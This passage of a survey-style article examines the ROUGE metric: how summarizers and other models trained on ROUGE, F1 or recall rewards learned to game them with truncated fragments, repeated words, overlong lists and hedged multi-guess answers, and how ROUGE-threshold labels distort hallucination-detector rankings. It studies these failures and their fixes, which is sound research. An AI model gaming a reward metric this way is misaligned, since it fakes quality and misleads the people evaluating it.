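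Sjöbergh concludes that human readers would not consider these texts good summaries, despite their high scores. Recall is the easiest of the three scores to inflate this way, because unmatched words lower only precision and F1. A byte limit like DUC's only partly prevents this, because more words fit within the limit if they are short.

Tuning can have a similar effect when nobody is trying to game the score. In a comment on hal's 2008 blog post *More complaining about automatic evaluation*, a DUC 2007 participant named Nitin described a system that chose sentences for a summary. His team had used an optimizer to set its weights, based on how much each added sentence raised ROUGE. The system ranked in the top 10 on all three ROUGE scores but 27th out of 30 for avoiding redundancy. One likely reason is that DUC used several references, so a summary that states a fact twice can match the words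 of two writers who put it differently.

### Training a network on ROUGE

A neural summarizer normally learns by predicting the next word of a reference summary from the article and the reference's earlier words. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, point out that this training never has the network continue from its own mistakes, and gives no credit for a good summary that words or orders things differently from the reference. ROUGE is a little more flexible, but the usual training method can't use it directly because that method needs a measure that changes smoothly with the network's weights, and ROUGE counts each word as either matching or not.

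Reinforcement learning gets around this by treating the score as a reward. For each article, the network writes one summary by drawing each word at random according to its own probabilities, and another by always taking the most probable word. A program scores both against the reference. If the random summary scores higher, training makes its words more probable, and if it scores lower, training makes them less probable. Training minimizes the loss

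$$L = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big) \sum_t \log p(y^s_t)$$

where *y<sup>s</sup>* is the random summary, *ŷ* is the other one, *r* is the reward, and *p* is the probability that the network gave each word of the random summary. If the random summary scores 0.45 and the other 0.40, the factor in front is −0.05, so a lower loss means a higher probability for that summary. If the random summary scores only 0.30, the factor is +0.10, which pushes its probability down twice as hard. How well the summary reads affects the loss only if it affects the score.

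Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-L as the reward and trained three versions of a network on CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. The first was trained only to predict the next word, the second was trained that way and then only on ROUGE, and the third was trained on a mixture of both. For 100 articles, five paid workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance without knowing where it came from.

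| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The ROUGE-only network had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the lowest ratings. Its most common fault was short, cut-off sentences near the end of a summary. One example, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ends with fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps", "In" and "And". That summary has a ROUGE-1 of 50.00, while the next-word network's summary of the same article has 41.58.

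These fragments raise the score. With Google's word splitting and no stemming, the summary's first four sentences have 24 matches in 39 words against a 61-word reference, for an F1 of 0.48. The fragments after them add 15 words and five matches ("Lewis", "Hamilton", "in", "race" and "and"), which raises F1 to 0.50. A third of the added words match, and F1 rises here as long as more than 24% of them do.

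The experiment provides little evidence about repetition, because the program blocked any three-word sequence already in the summary. It does show that ROUGE can be useful as part of a training goal, since the mixture had better scores and ratings than next-word training alone.

The choice of ROUGE score also mattered. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

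*Closed-Book Training to Improve Summarization Encoder Memory* (Jiang and Bansal, 2018) also adopted the mixture, citing the fluency problem, but did not retest ROUGE-only training. Adding a ROUGE-L reward to the usual training of the Pointer-Generator with coverage raised ROUGE-1 from 39.22 to 39.59 and METEOR from 18.70 to 19.70. METEOR wasn't the reward, so its rise suggests that the benefit went beyond the score used in training.

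### Rewarding ROUGE-1 itself

Xu and Fung (2019), in *A Novel Repetition Normalized Adversarial Reward for Headline Generation*, trained the Pointer-Generator to write headlines for *New York Times* articles. With ROUGE-1 F1 as the reward, the headlines always ran to the maximum length, so Xu and Fung switched to ROUGE-L. They give no figures for the ROUGE-1 runs, but the break-even rule makes the result plausible. The network scored about 0.25 on ROUGE-1 before this training, so extra words raised the score if more than one in eight matched. Words like "to", "in" and "for" may match that often for a while, even with clipping.

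Tuning for ROUGE-L caused a different problem. Xu and Fung measured the *repetition rate*, the share of a headline's words that repeat an earlier word in it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 24.68 | 10.92 | 21.78 | 9.54% |
| ROUGE-L reward | 28.65 | 9.70 | 23.89 | 13.42% |
| ROUGE-L reward with repetition penalty | 27.51 | 9.39 | 23.54 | 4.23% |

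In one example, the reference is "edging closer to another title in manchester". The network without ROUGE training wrote "manchester united to retain second english premier title", which scores 26.43 on ROUGE-L because only "to" and "title" match in order. After ROUGE training, it wrote "manchester united to second title in manchester united", which scores 52.86 because "to", "title", "in" and the second "manchester" match in order.

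The penalty multiplies the reward by one minus the repetition rate, so a headline with 2 repeated words out of 8 keeps 75% of its reward. This cut repetition to less than half its original rate and lowered ROUGE-1 by about one point, but the headlines were still often incoherent. Some ended abruptly after a function word, like the fragments in the Button summary. Xu and Fung got more natural headlines by adding to the reward a second network trained to tell real headlines from generated ones.

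### Rewards learned from people

Another approach is to replace ROUGE with a reward based on human ratings. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used 2,500 rated summaries of 500 CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. Each article had a reference summary and one from each of four systems, and five workers rated each summary.

Böhm and colleagues first checked whether ROUGE could identify good summaries, defined as those with a high average rating that also ranked in the top two for their article. Only 39% of the summaries ROUGE-1 picked out were good by this definition. This is a serious problem because training relies on the reward to compare summaries of the same article.

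They then trained a network to predict which of two summaries people would rate higher. Its only inputs are the article and the summary, so it doesn't need a reference summary. Of the summaries it picked out, 56% were good. To compare the rewards, they trained the same summarization system with each one. The system selects sentences from an article and then rewrites them, and only the selection step uses the reward. Three people rated its summaries of 20 articles on a scale from 1 to 3.

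| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Human rating | Higher-rated summary | Summaries with redundant sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 15% of articles | 6 |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 75% of articles | 2 |

The learned reward gave lower ROUGE scores, better ratings and less redundancy. Part of the redundancy under ROUGE may come from scoring each sentence separately. Each time the system selected a sentence, it got a reward based on that sentence's ROUGE-L with the corresponding reference sentence. Clipping limits repeated matches within one text, so a near-copy of an earlier sentence could earn credit again when scored separately. Only the final reward, the ROUGE-1 of the whole summary, counted repeated words across the summary together.

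In a second test with 30 articles and five raters, ROUGE-1 and human ratings ranked three systems that copy sentences in opposite orders. The system with the highest ROUGE-1 (41.5) had the lowest rating (1.66), and the system with the lowest ROUGE-1 (39.6), which used the learned reward, had the highest rating (2.52). These systems differed in more than their rewards, though. The one with the highest ROUGE-1 also produced the longest summaries, at 94.5 tokens compared with about 85 for the others, and Böhm and colleagues think this explains its score.

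*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested ROUGE as a goal without training a network on it. The researchers had a language model write many summaries of the same Reddit post and kept the one with the highest score. This is called *best-of-N*, and a larger N means stronger optimization. They went up to 2,048 summaries per post and asked people to compare the winners with the reference summaries. Choosing by ROUGE helped at first, but the benefit peaked sooner and much lower than it did with networks trained on human preferences. After that, ROUGE made summaries worse much faster than the learned rewards did.

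Learned rewards can also fail when they are optimized too far. When Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers against an earlier version of their reward network, quality rose and then fell. Eventually, the network's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

Learned rewards can favor length and repetition as well. When people edited a summary to improve it and made it shorter, the larger reward network scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. The network also scored a post's title higher than the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time. The summarizers trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries than the references. Adjusting for length lowered people's preference for them by about five points, but people still chose the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time.

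### Overlap rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train systems on overlap scores. *LexLattice* (2026), a system that builds summaries in several languages by selecting paragraphs, uses the average of the ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L F1 scores as the reward in its second stage of training. It can do little to exploit this reward, because it can't write new text or select the same paragraph twice, and it cuts every summary at a fixed number of words.

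Word-overlap rewards are also common for search agents, which are language models that look up information before answering a question. Their reference answers are usually only a few words long. *ZeroSearch* (2025) uses the ROUGE-1 F1 formula as its reward to discourage long answers. With an exact-match reward, the model often wrote very long answers to improve its chances of including the correct one. A strict exact match would give such answers no reward, so the check probably accepted any answer that contained the reference. Such a reward works much like recall, which can't fall when an answer gets longer.

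Tuning for F1 instead of recall reduces the incentive to write long text, but a model can still raise its expected score by hedging. Suppose the reference is one word and the model has two guesses, each with a 50% chance of being right. If it outputs one guess, its expected F1 is 0.5. If it outputs both, recall is 1 and precision is 0.5, so F1 is always about 0.67.

| Answer | Expected F1 | Expected strict exact match |
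|---|---|---|
| One guess | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both guesses | 0.67 | 0 |

Giving both guesses always produces one match in a two-word answer, for an F1 of 2/3. More generally, adding a second guess raises the expected F1 if it is more than half as likely to be correct as the first, which is a version of the break-even rule.

Experiments with search agents fit this only in part. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), F1 training gave answers about 18% longer on average than exact-match training over the first 250 steps (2.85 compared with 2.42). It was also less stable, and the final model did worse on both exact match and F1. In *R1-Searcher* (2025), the F1 reward instead gave better final results than exact match, by up to 52.6% on average. Responses were also longer under F1, but the length measure may include the model's reasoning and searches as well as its answers.

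This may be because exact match gives no reward for a nearly correct answer, so a model that starts out weak has little to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) tests this by comparing exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum reward of 0.1 for answers in the right format.

In *AffectGPT-R1*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions of a person in a video, and it learned to give long lists of emotion words. The reward wasn't ROUGE, but it also depended on matches between the model's words and a human list. Synonyms didn't affect the score, but each additional word was another chance to match.

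Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward by a factor when the model names more emotions than the human list does. The table shows how much of the reward would remain under each penalty if the model named six emotions and the human list had two.

| Penalty | Share of reward kept | Score on the test data | Overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68.39 | Yes |
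| Mild | 0.39 | 68.05 | No |
| Medium | 0.33 | 67.79 | No |
| Strict | 0.20 | 67.44 | No |

All three penalties stopped the long lists, and the mild one lowered the score by only 0.34 points. The strict one also weakened the reward itself, so Lian and colleagues recommend the other two. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes the same behavior and also uses three penalties, but the two papers are so similar that they probably aren't independent evidence.

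A model can exploit recall and F1 rewards even when a language model judges the matches instead of a program that counts words. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it for agreeing with human critiques, as judged by a language model. With a recall reward, the model wrote too many critiques. With an F1 reward, it eventually learned to repeat identical ones, presumably because the judge counted each copy as another match, as ROUGE does with repeated words when counts are not clipped. To prevent this, the researchers instructed the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

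Other researchers add safeguards in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities* (2026) uses SARI as the reward. SARI compares a simplified sentence with both the original and human-written simplifications. Because the model might learn to copy the original or write too much, the researchers added a penalty for each. The length penalty applies only when the output is more than five words longer than the reference.

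Summaries of several documents show both an observed problem and one that researchers looked for without finding. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, saw summaries up to five times the target length in early trials. They don't say which reward those trials used, so the cause may not have been ROUGE. They then added a length reward:

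$$R_{\text{len}} = e^{-|L_{\text{target}} - L_{\text{summary}}|/L_{\text{target}}}$$

The length term is 1 at the target length, 0.61 for a summary half as long and 0.37 for one twice as long. The overlap reward is the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L (the cube root of their product). A list of keywords that shares no word pairs with the reference therefore gets an overlap reward of zero, however many single words match.

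With these protections, training on ROUGE didn't always give the highest ROUGE. On news articles, a small model trained on the overlap and length rewards had a ROUGE-1 of 41.43, compared with 43.24 for the same model with ordinary next-word training. On scientific papers, the model trained on the rewards scored higher, with 35.20 compared with 33.61.

Li and colleagues also worried that training might teach the model to overuse words that earn a reward. Two of them read 200 randomly chosen summaries from their trained models and found no excessive repetition of topic words. If they would have noticed every case, the true rate is probably below about 1.5%. However, they were looking for words favored by a separate reward for covering the right topics, and ROUGE-1 gives just as much credit for function words. They did find some very long, repetitive outputs, mostly from the model with next-word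 training, which produced them more than 3% of the time. The models trained with the topic reward did so less than 0.2% of the time.

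## ROUGE as a test of whether an answer is correct

Researchers also use ROUGE to label answers as right or wrong. This is common in work on *hallucinations*, the false statements that language models make up. To test a program that detects hallucinations, researchers need thousands of labeled answers. Human labeling is slow and expensive, so they compare each answer with a short reference answer and label it correct if its ROUGE score is above a threshold.

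Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was above 0.3, a rule that later papers often follow. They were testing a detector called *semantic entropy*, which has a model answer the same question several times and groups the answers that mean the same thing. The more the answers spread over different groups, the less certain the model is. For example, if a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1, the entropy, a measure of spread, is 0.94 when each wording counts separately but 0.33 when the first two count as one answer. So a detector that ignores differences in wording was tested against labels that depend on them.

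Most of these papers use ROUGE-L, but the results largely carry over to ROUGE-1. The two scores are always the same against a one-word reference. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) found that most references in the usual question sets have only one or two words. On two of these sets, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L labels ranked the detectors in the same order.

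Ielanskyi and colleagues also list the labeling methods of 14 earlier papers. Five used ROUGE, and three more used an F1 score, probably the word-overlap F1 common in question answering, which is nearly the same as ROUGE-1 F1. Two papers from 2026 still use ROUGE, with different thresholds. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L is above 0.1, while *Lowest Span Confidence* requires at least 0.5. If the reference is one word, a correct ten-word answer containing that word has an F1 of 0.18, which meets only the first threshold.

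### Grading a detector with AUROC

A detector gives each answer an uncertainty score, and a good detector gives wrong answers higher scores than correct ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty}}{\text{all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer}}$$

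A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three correct answers have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have 0.4 and 0.9. Of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, only the pair with 0.6 and 0.4 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Now suppose the correct answer with the score of 0.6 is a long sentence, and its ROUGE is below the threshold, so it is labeled wrong. That leaves two answers labeled correct (0.1 and 0.2) and three labeled wrong (0.4, 0.6 and 0.9). All six pairs are in the right order, so the labeling mistake raises AUROC to 1.0 even though the detector hasn't changed.

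### ROUGE labels and human labels

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, checked how often such mistakes happen. They had two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. The prompt asked for the briefest possible answer. They labeled every answer twice, once with the ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and once with an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, given the question and the reference answer.

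Three people then labeled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. The published precision and recall imply the counts below. Precision is the share of answers the method marked wrong that really were wrong, and recall is the share of the 70 real errors that it caught.

| Method | Answers labeled wrong | Really wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L threshold | 167 | 67 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
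| LLM judge | 91 | 67 | 0.74 | 0.96 |

Both methods caught the same number of errors, but the ROUGE threshold marked as wrong 100 of the 130 answers that people considered correct, compared with 24 for the judge. On this sample, the ROUGE rule's precision was only slightly higher than the 0.35 that would result from labeling all 200 answers wrong.

The sample makes ROUGE look worse than it usually is, because Janiak and colleagues deliberately included answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. But each method missed only three of the 70 real errors, so the two must have agreed on at least 64 of them.

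On the full data, ROUGE agreed with the judge better than most other automatic scores. The table shows each score's AUROC for separating answers the judge marked correct from those it marked wrong. For the last two columns, the prompt included five sample questions with short answers.

| Score | Llama | Mistral | Llama, with examples | Mistral, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.921 | 0.878 |
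| UniEval | 0.830 | 0.706 | 0.933 | 0.801 |
| SummaC | 0.782 | 0.778 | 0.776 | 0.795 |
| BERTScore | 0.769 | 0.730 | 0.848 | 0.770 |
| BLEU | 0.624 | 0.682 | 0.536 | 0.627 |

These figures don't depend on a threshold, which suggests that the fixed cutoff of 0.3 causes much of the problem. Without examples in the prompt, only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers passed the ROUGE threshold, while the judge accepted 39.0%. With examples, 20.9% passed the threshold and the judge accepted 35.8%. For Llama with examples, the two rates were nearly the same, at 28.1% and 29.2%. The threshold works tolerably well when a model writes answers in the same short form as the references.

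Janiak and colleagues give an example of the most common mistake, in which a correct answer fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so only one of the answer's 12 words matches, and its F1 is 2/13, or 0.15. Wrong answers can also pass. For a question about the number of episodes in a television season, "23 episodes" passes with a score of 0.50 against the reference "24 episodes".

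In question answering, a long answer can't get a high ROUGE F1 score against a one- or two-word reference. In Janiak and colleagues' data, Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether they were right or wrong.

### Detectors that looked better than they were

Janiak and colleagues then graded the same detectors against both sets of labels. The table shows results for Mistral on NQ-Open without examples in the prompt. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model gave its own words, on average. Eigenscore and eRank are calculated from the model's internal activations. The last row uses only the answer's length, treating longer answers as more likely to be wrong.

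| Detector | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 |

With ROUGE labels, counting words beat every detector. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy moved from the bottom of this table to the top.

The paper's headline figure, a fall of "up to 45.9%", is for perplexity. It is the difference between the two scores (0.268) divided by the lower score (0.584). Measured from the starting score of 0.852, the fall is 31%. But a detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and perplexity's lead over guessing shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

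This was the worst case. Llama's scores changed much less, and some rose. Averaged over the three question sets, its score for perplexity rose from 0.715 to 0.725 and its score for semantic entropy from 0.751 to 0.760. The judge's mistakes may also have lowered some of the scores.

### The repetition test

Janiak and colleagues also copied the sentences in Mistral's answers one, two or four times, without changing the facts, and measured AUROC again.

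| Question set | Original answers | 1 repetition | 2 repetitions | 4 repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

The paper's table titled "ROUGE scores can be manipulated through simple repetition" is easy to misread. Its figures are AUROC, so they show an improvement in a detector's apparent skill at finding wrong answers. The test doesn't show that repeating an answer raises its ROUGE score.

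Neither the main text nor the appendix names the detector. It was probably perplexity, because the starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA equal those for Mistral's perplexity without examples in the prompt. The starting value for SQuAD doesn't match, however, because perplexity scored 0.516 there.

The paper also doesn't specify whether the ROUGE labels came from the original answers or the repeated ones. If they came from the repeated ones, F1 probably fell. For example, if the correct answer is "In 1813" and the reference is "1813", F1 is 0.67 for one copy, 0.40 for two and 0.29 for three, which is below the threshold. Repetition would then relabel more and more correct answers as wrong until only the very shortest passed, and a detector whose scores depend on length could easily pick those out. If the labels stayed the same, the gain must have come from the effect of repetition on the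 detector's scores. In both cases, AUROC rose without any change in what the answers claim.

### Why labeling mistakes favor some detectors

Mistakes in the labels are less harmful if they are random. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out their effect on AUROC. Let *a* be the share of answers labeled correct that really are correct, and *b* the share labeled wrong that really are wrong. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their formula simplifies to

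$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (a + b - 1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.6, the factor in the middle is 0.5. Two detectors with true scores of 0.80 and 0.70 then appear to score 0.65 and 0.60. Both appear worse than they are, but the better one still scores higher, as it does for any labels with *a + b* above 1.

The ranking of detectors can change if the labeling mistakes are related to a detector's scores, for example through answer length. One of the simplest detectors multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each word of its answer and treats a low product as a sign of uncertainty. If every word has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59 for a five-word answer and 0.12 for a 20-word answer, so the longer answer looks less certain even though the model was equally sure of every word. A ROUGE threshold is also more likely to fail the longer answer. If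 that answer is correct, the detector gets credit for agreeing with a labeling mistake.

Santilli and colleagues tested this with four models, four question sets, eight types of detector and seven ways of labeling answers, including ROUGE-1 F1 with a threshold of 0.1. They prompted the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", which makes answers longer than the references. Detectors that used only answer length were competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity (embeddings are numerical representations of a text's meaning), but came last when the labels came from an LLM judge.

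Santilli and colleagues also had four people rate each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The LLM judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts agree on the facts, came closest to the human ratings. Most of the word-overlap labels did poorly, and the best threshold for ROUGE-L F1 changed with the question set and with how wordy the answers were. The team therefore recommends using an LLM judge after checking it against human ratings.

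ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1.0 was the exception among the overlap scores, ranking third for agreement with people. An answer passes only if it contains every word of the reference in the right order, and because the score measures recall, it doesn't penalize extra words. This rule would correctly accept the long answer about *Pride and Prejudice* and reject "23 episodes". It would still reject correct answers that use different words, such as "elevation" when the reference is "relief", another of Janiak and colleagues' examples. It would also accept an answer that lists several guesses as long as one is right, the same weakness recall has as a training reward.

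Researchers can also pick labels that suit their own detector, deliberately or not. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that answer length, used as a detector, ranked in the top three in 31% of tests when labels were averaged over several LLM judges, and in 56% with the most favorable labels. For a detector based on the least probable word in the answer, the share rose from 13% to 50%.

Getting the same result at several thresholds can't rule out the bias against long answers, because the labels at every threshold share it. *Semantic Density* (2024) varied the ROUGE-L threshold from 0.1 to 1.0, and its detector led throughout. Its AUROC generally rose with the threshold while most rivals' fell, which the paper takes as a sign that better labels might widen its lead. But a stricter threshold isn't necessarily more accurate, since at 1.0 only an exact copy of the reference could pass. *FUSE* (2026)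 ran a similar check on questions about images, and its detector also led at every threshold.

Some recent papers replace or supplement ROUGE labels. *Lowest Span Confidence* reports results for both ROUGE and embedding-based labels. *Directional Concentration Uncertainty* switched to embeddings in one experiment after finding ROUGE-L unsuitable. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to check whether the answer and the reference imply each other. Santilli and colleagues warn that embedding scores can also have a length bias, so switching to them may not solve the problem.

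### When length really is a warning sign

Wrong answers tend to be longer, so a detector that responds to length isn't necessarily exploiting a flaw in the labels. In the tests with examples in the prompt, the length of Mistral's answers predicted the judge's labels with an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) found a stronger pattern on a data set with responses of very different lengths. For one model, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained hallucinations, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

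Janiak and colleagues tested whether length itself causes errors by asking for answers of different lengths. Accuracy was 69.7% when the prompt asked for the briefest possible answer and 60.4% when it asked for a detailed one. Longer answers contain more statements that could be wrong, so some of this drop may be a direct effect of length. But when they rewrote TriviaQA questions to be vaguer, accuracy fell from 66.4% to 56.4% and the answers also got longer. A model that doesn't know the answer may write more, in which case length is a sign of errors rather than their cause. The paper's appendix favors this explanation.

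Researchers can check whether a detector does more than measure length. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a detector that uses the model's confidence at the first word of its answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the correlation between the detector's score and answer length was between −0.13 and −0.16 for three models. Among answers with the same correctness label, it was only between −0.02 and −0.04, so most of the link came from wrong answers being longer. On TriviaQA, a correlation of up to −0.18 remained, which the paper lists as a limitation.

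### Answers that are supposed to be long

A fixed threshold makes little sense for questions that need a paragraph-long answer, but researchers still use ROUGE-L to score the answers. For *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,236 long answers from seven language models and had people rate 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. The questions came from ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), ANTIQUE (open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers) and WikiEval (factual questions about Wikipedia pages).

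They sorted the answers into five equal groups by length. ROUGE-L and BERTScore both fell as answers got longer. The same happens with short references, although these references are much longer. The LLM judges tended to favor longer answers and rarely gave them low scores. On ANTIQUE, their ratings rose more with length than the human ratings did.

The next table compares ROUGE-L with the most detailed GPT-4o judging prompt. It gives each one's rank correlation with the human ratings, apparently calculated over all seven models' answers together.

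| Question set | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE | −0.08 | 0.85 |
| WikiEval | 0.56 | 0.49 |

ROUGE-L was useless for open-ended questions, where good answers can have little in common, but it matched or beat the judge on WikiEval, where each question has a definite answer. The WikiEval result rests on only 350 answers to 50 questions. On ASQA, checking whether the long text contained the short reference answers correlated at 0.41 with the human ratings, well above ROUGE-L's correlation. Like recall, that check doesn't penalize an answer for the words around the fact.

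## Agreement with human ratings before large language models

Researchers built ROUGE to rank summarization systems, and they have tested it most on that task. In each of these tests, several systems summarize the same articles, people rate the summaries, and a program computes their ROUGE scores. The correlation between the ratings and the scores shows how well ROUGE can substitute for human raters.

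Papers use different correlation coefficients. Pearson's correlation is highest when the points lie on a rising straight line, and Spearman's applies the same formula to ranks. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, where tau is Kendall's coefficient. Tau is usually the lowest of the three for the same data. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.8 corresponds to a tau of about 0.59.

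### Two levels of correlation

Researchers can calculate the correlation with human ratings in two ways. *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) describes *system-level correlation* as a test of how well a metric compares summarization systems, and *summary-level correlation* as a test of whether it can compare different systems' summaries of the same text.

Let $x_{ij}$ be the ROUGE score of system *i* on article *j*, and $z_{ij}$ the human rating of the same summary. With *M* articles, the definitions are

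$$r_{\text{system}} = \text{corr}_i\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_j x_{ij},\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_j z_{ij}\Big) \qquad r_{\text{summary}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \text{corr}_i\big(x_{ij},\ z_{ij}\big)$$

System-level correlation is the correlation between systems' average ROUGE-1 scores and their average human ratings. Summary-level correlation is calculated separately for each article and then averaged across articles.

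The invented scores below illustrate how much ROUGE-1 and human ratings can disagree. Each cell gives a ROUGE-1 score from 0 to 100, followed by a human rating from 1 to 5.

| System | Article 1 | Article 2 | Article 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 / 5 | 36 / 4 | 42 / 3 | 42 / 4 |
| B | 40 / 4 | 46 / 3 | 34 / 2 | 40 / 3 |
| C | 32 / 3 | 38 / 2 | 44 / 1 | 38 / 2 |
| *Kendall's tau* | *1.00* | *−0.33* | *−0.33* | *1.00* |

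The systems' averages are in the same order for ROUGE-1 and the raters, so the system-level correlation is 1.00. The summary-level correlation, the mean of the three article columns, is only 0.11. The raters preferred system A's summary of every article, but it had the highest ROUGE-1 score for only one of the three. Individual scores are up to 6 points from their system's average, while the systems' averages are only 2 points apart. Averaging over the articles cancels these deviations and leaves the difference between the systems.

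A rough model shows what the correlation depends on. Suppose each ROUGE-1 score is the system's true quality, expressed in ROUGE points, plus a random error. If the systems' quality has a standard deviation of *s* and the errors have a standard deviation of *e*, the expected system-level correlation over *M* articles is about

$$r \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2/M}}$$

The table uses an *e* of 10 points, which is in the range that Krishnappa and colleagues measured for a single model's answers.

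| Articles averaged | Systems far apart (*s* = 2) | Systems close together (*s* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.45 |

ROUGE-1 therefore agrees with people much better when researchers average many texts and when the systems really differ. The model leaves out errors in the human ratings and treats ROUGE's errors as random. Averaging more articles doesn't reduce a consistent bias, such as the extra credit ROUGE-1 gives to longer summaries.

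Summary-level correlation can also be higher than system-level correlation. If several systems are about equally good on average but do well on different articles, ROUGE-1 might give higher scores to the better summaries of each article and still rank the systems almost at random, because their averages differ so little.

### The original evidence

Lin compared ROUGE with the coverage scores that NIST's assessors gave to the DUC summaries from 2001 to 2003. The table shows system-level Pearson correlations between those scores and ROUGE-1 recall, computed with one reference.

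| Task | Systems | Summaries judged per system | All words | Stop words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words (2001) | 12 | 149 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| One article, 100 words (2002) | 14 | 295 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| One article, about 10 words (2003) | 14 | 624 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Several articles, 100 words (2001) | 14 | 29 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Several articles, 100 words (2002) | 10 | 59 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
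| Several articles, 100 words (2003) | 18 | 30 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The correlations are highest where the assessors judged the most summaries. Lin thought the small samples might explain the lower values for summaries of several articles. With 14 systems, a correlation has to be above 0.53 to differ significantly from zero, so 0.48 is not significant.

Removing stop words raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.86. Lin's version without stop words was probably also stemmed, but stemming alone raised the correlation only to 0.56, so most of the gain came from removing stop words. This makes sense if many function-word matches are noise, as the scores of unrelated texts suggest. For 10-word summaries, however, removing stop words lowered the correlation from 0.96 to 0.90. Such short texts contain few function words, and removing them leaves even fewer words to count.

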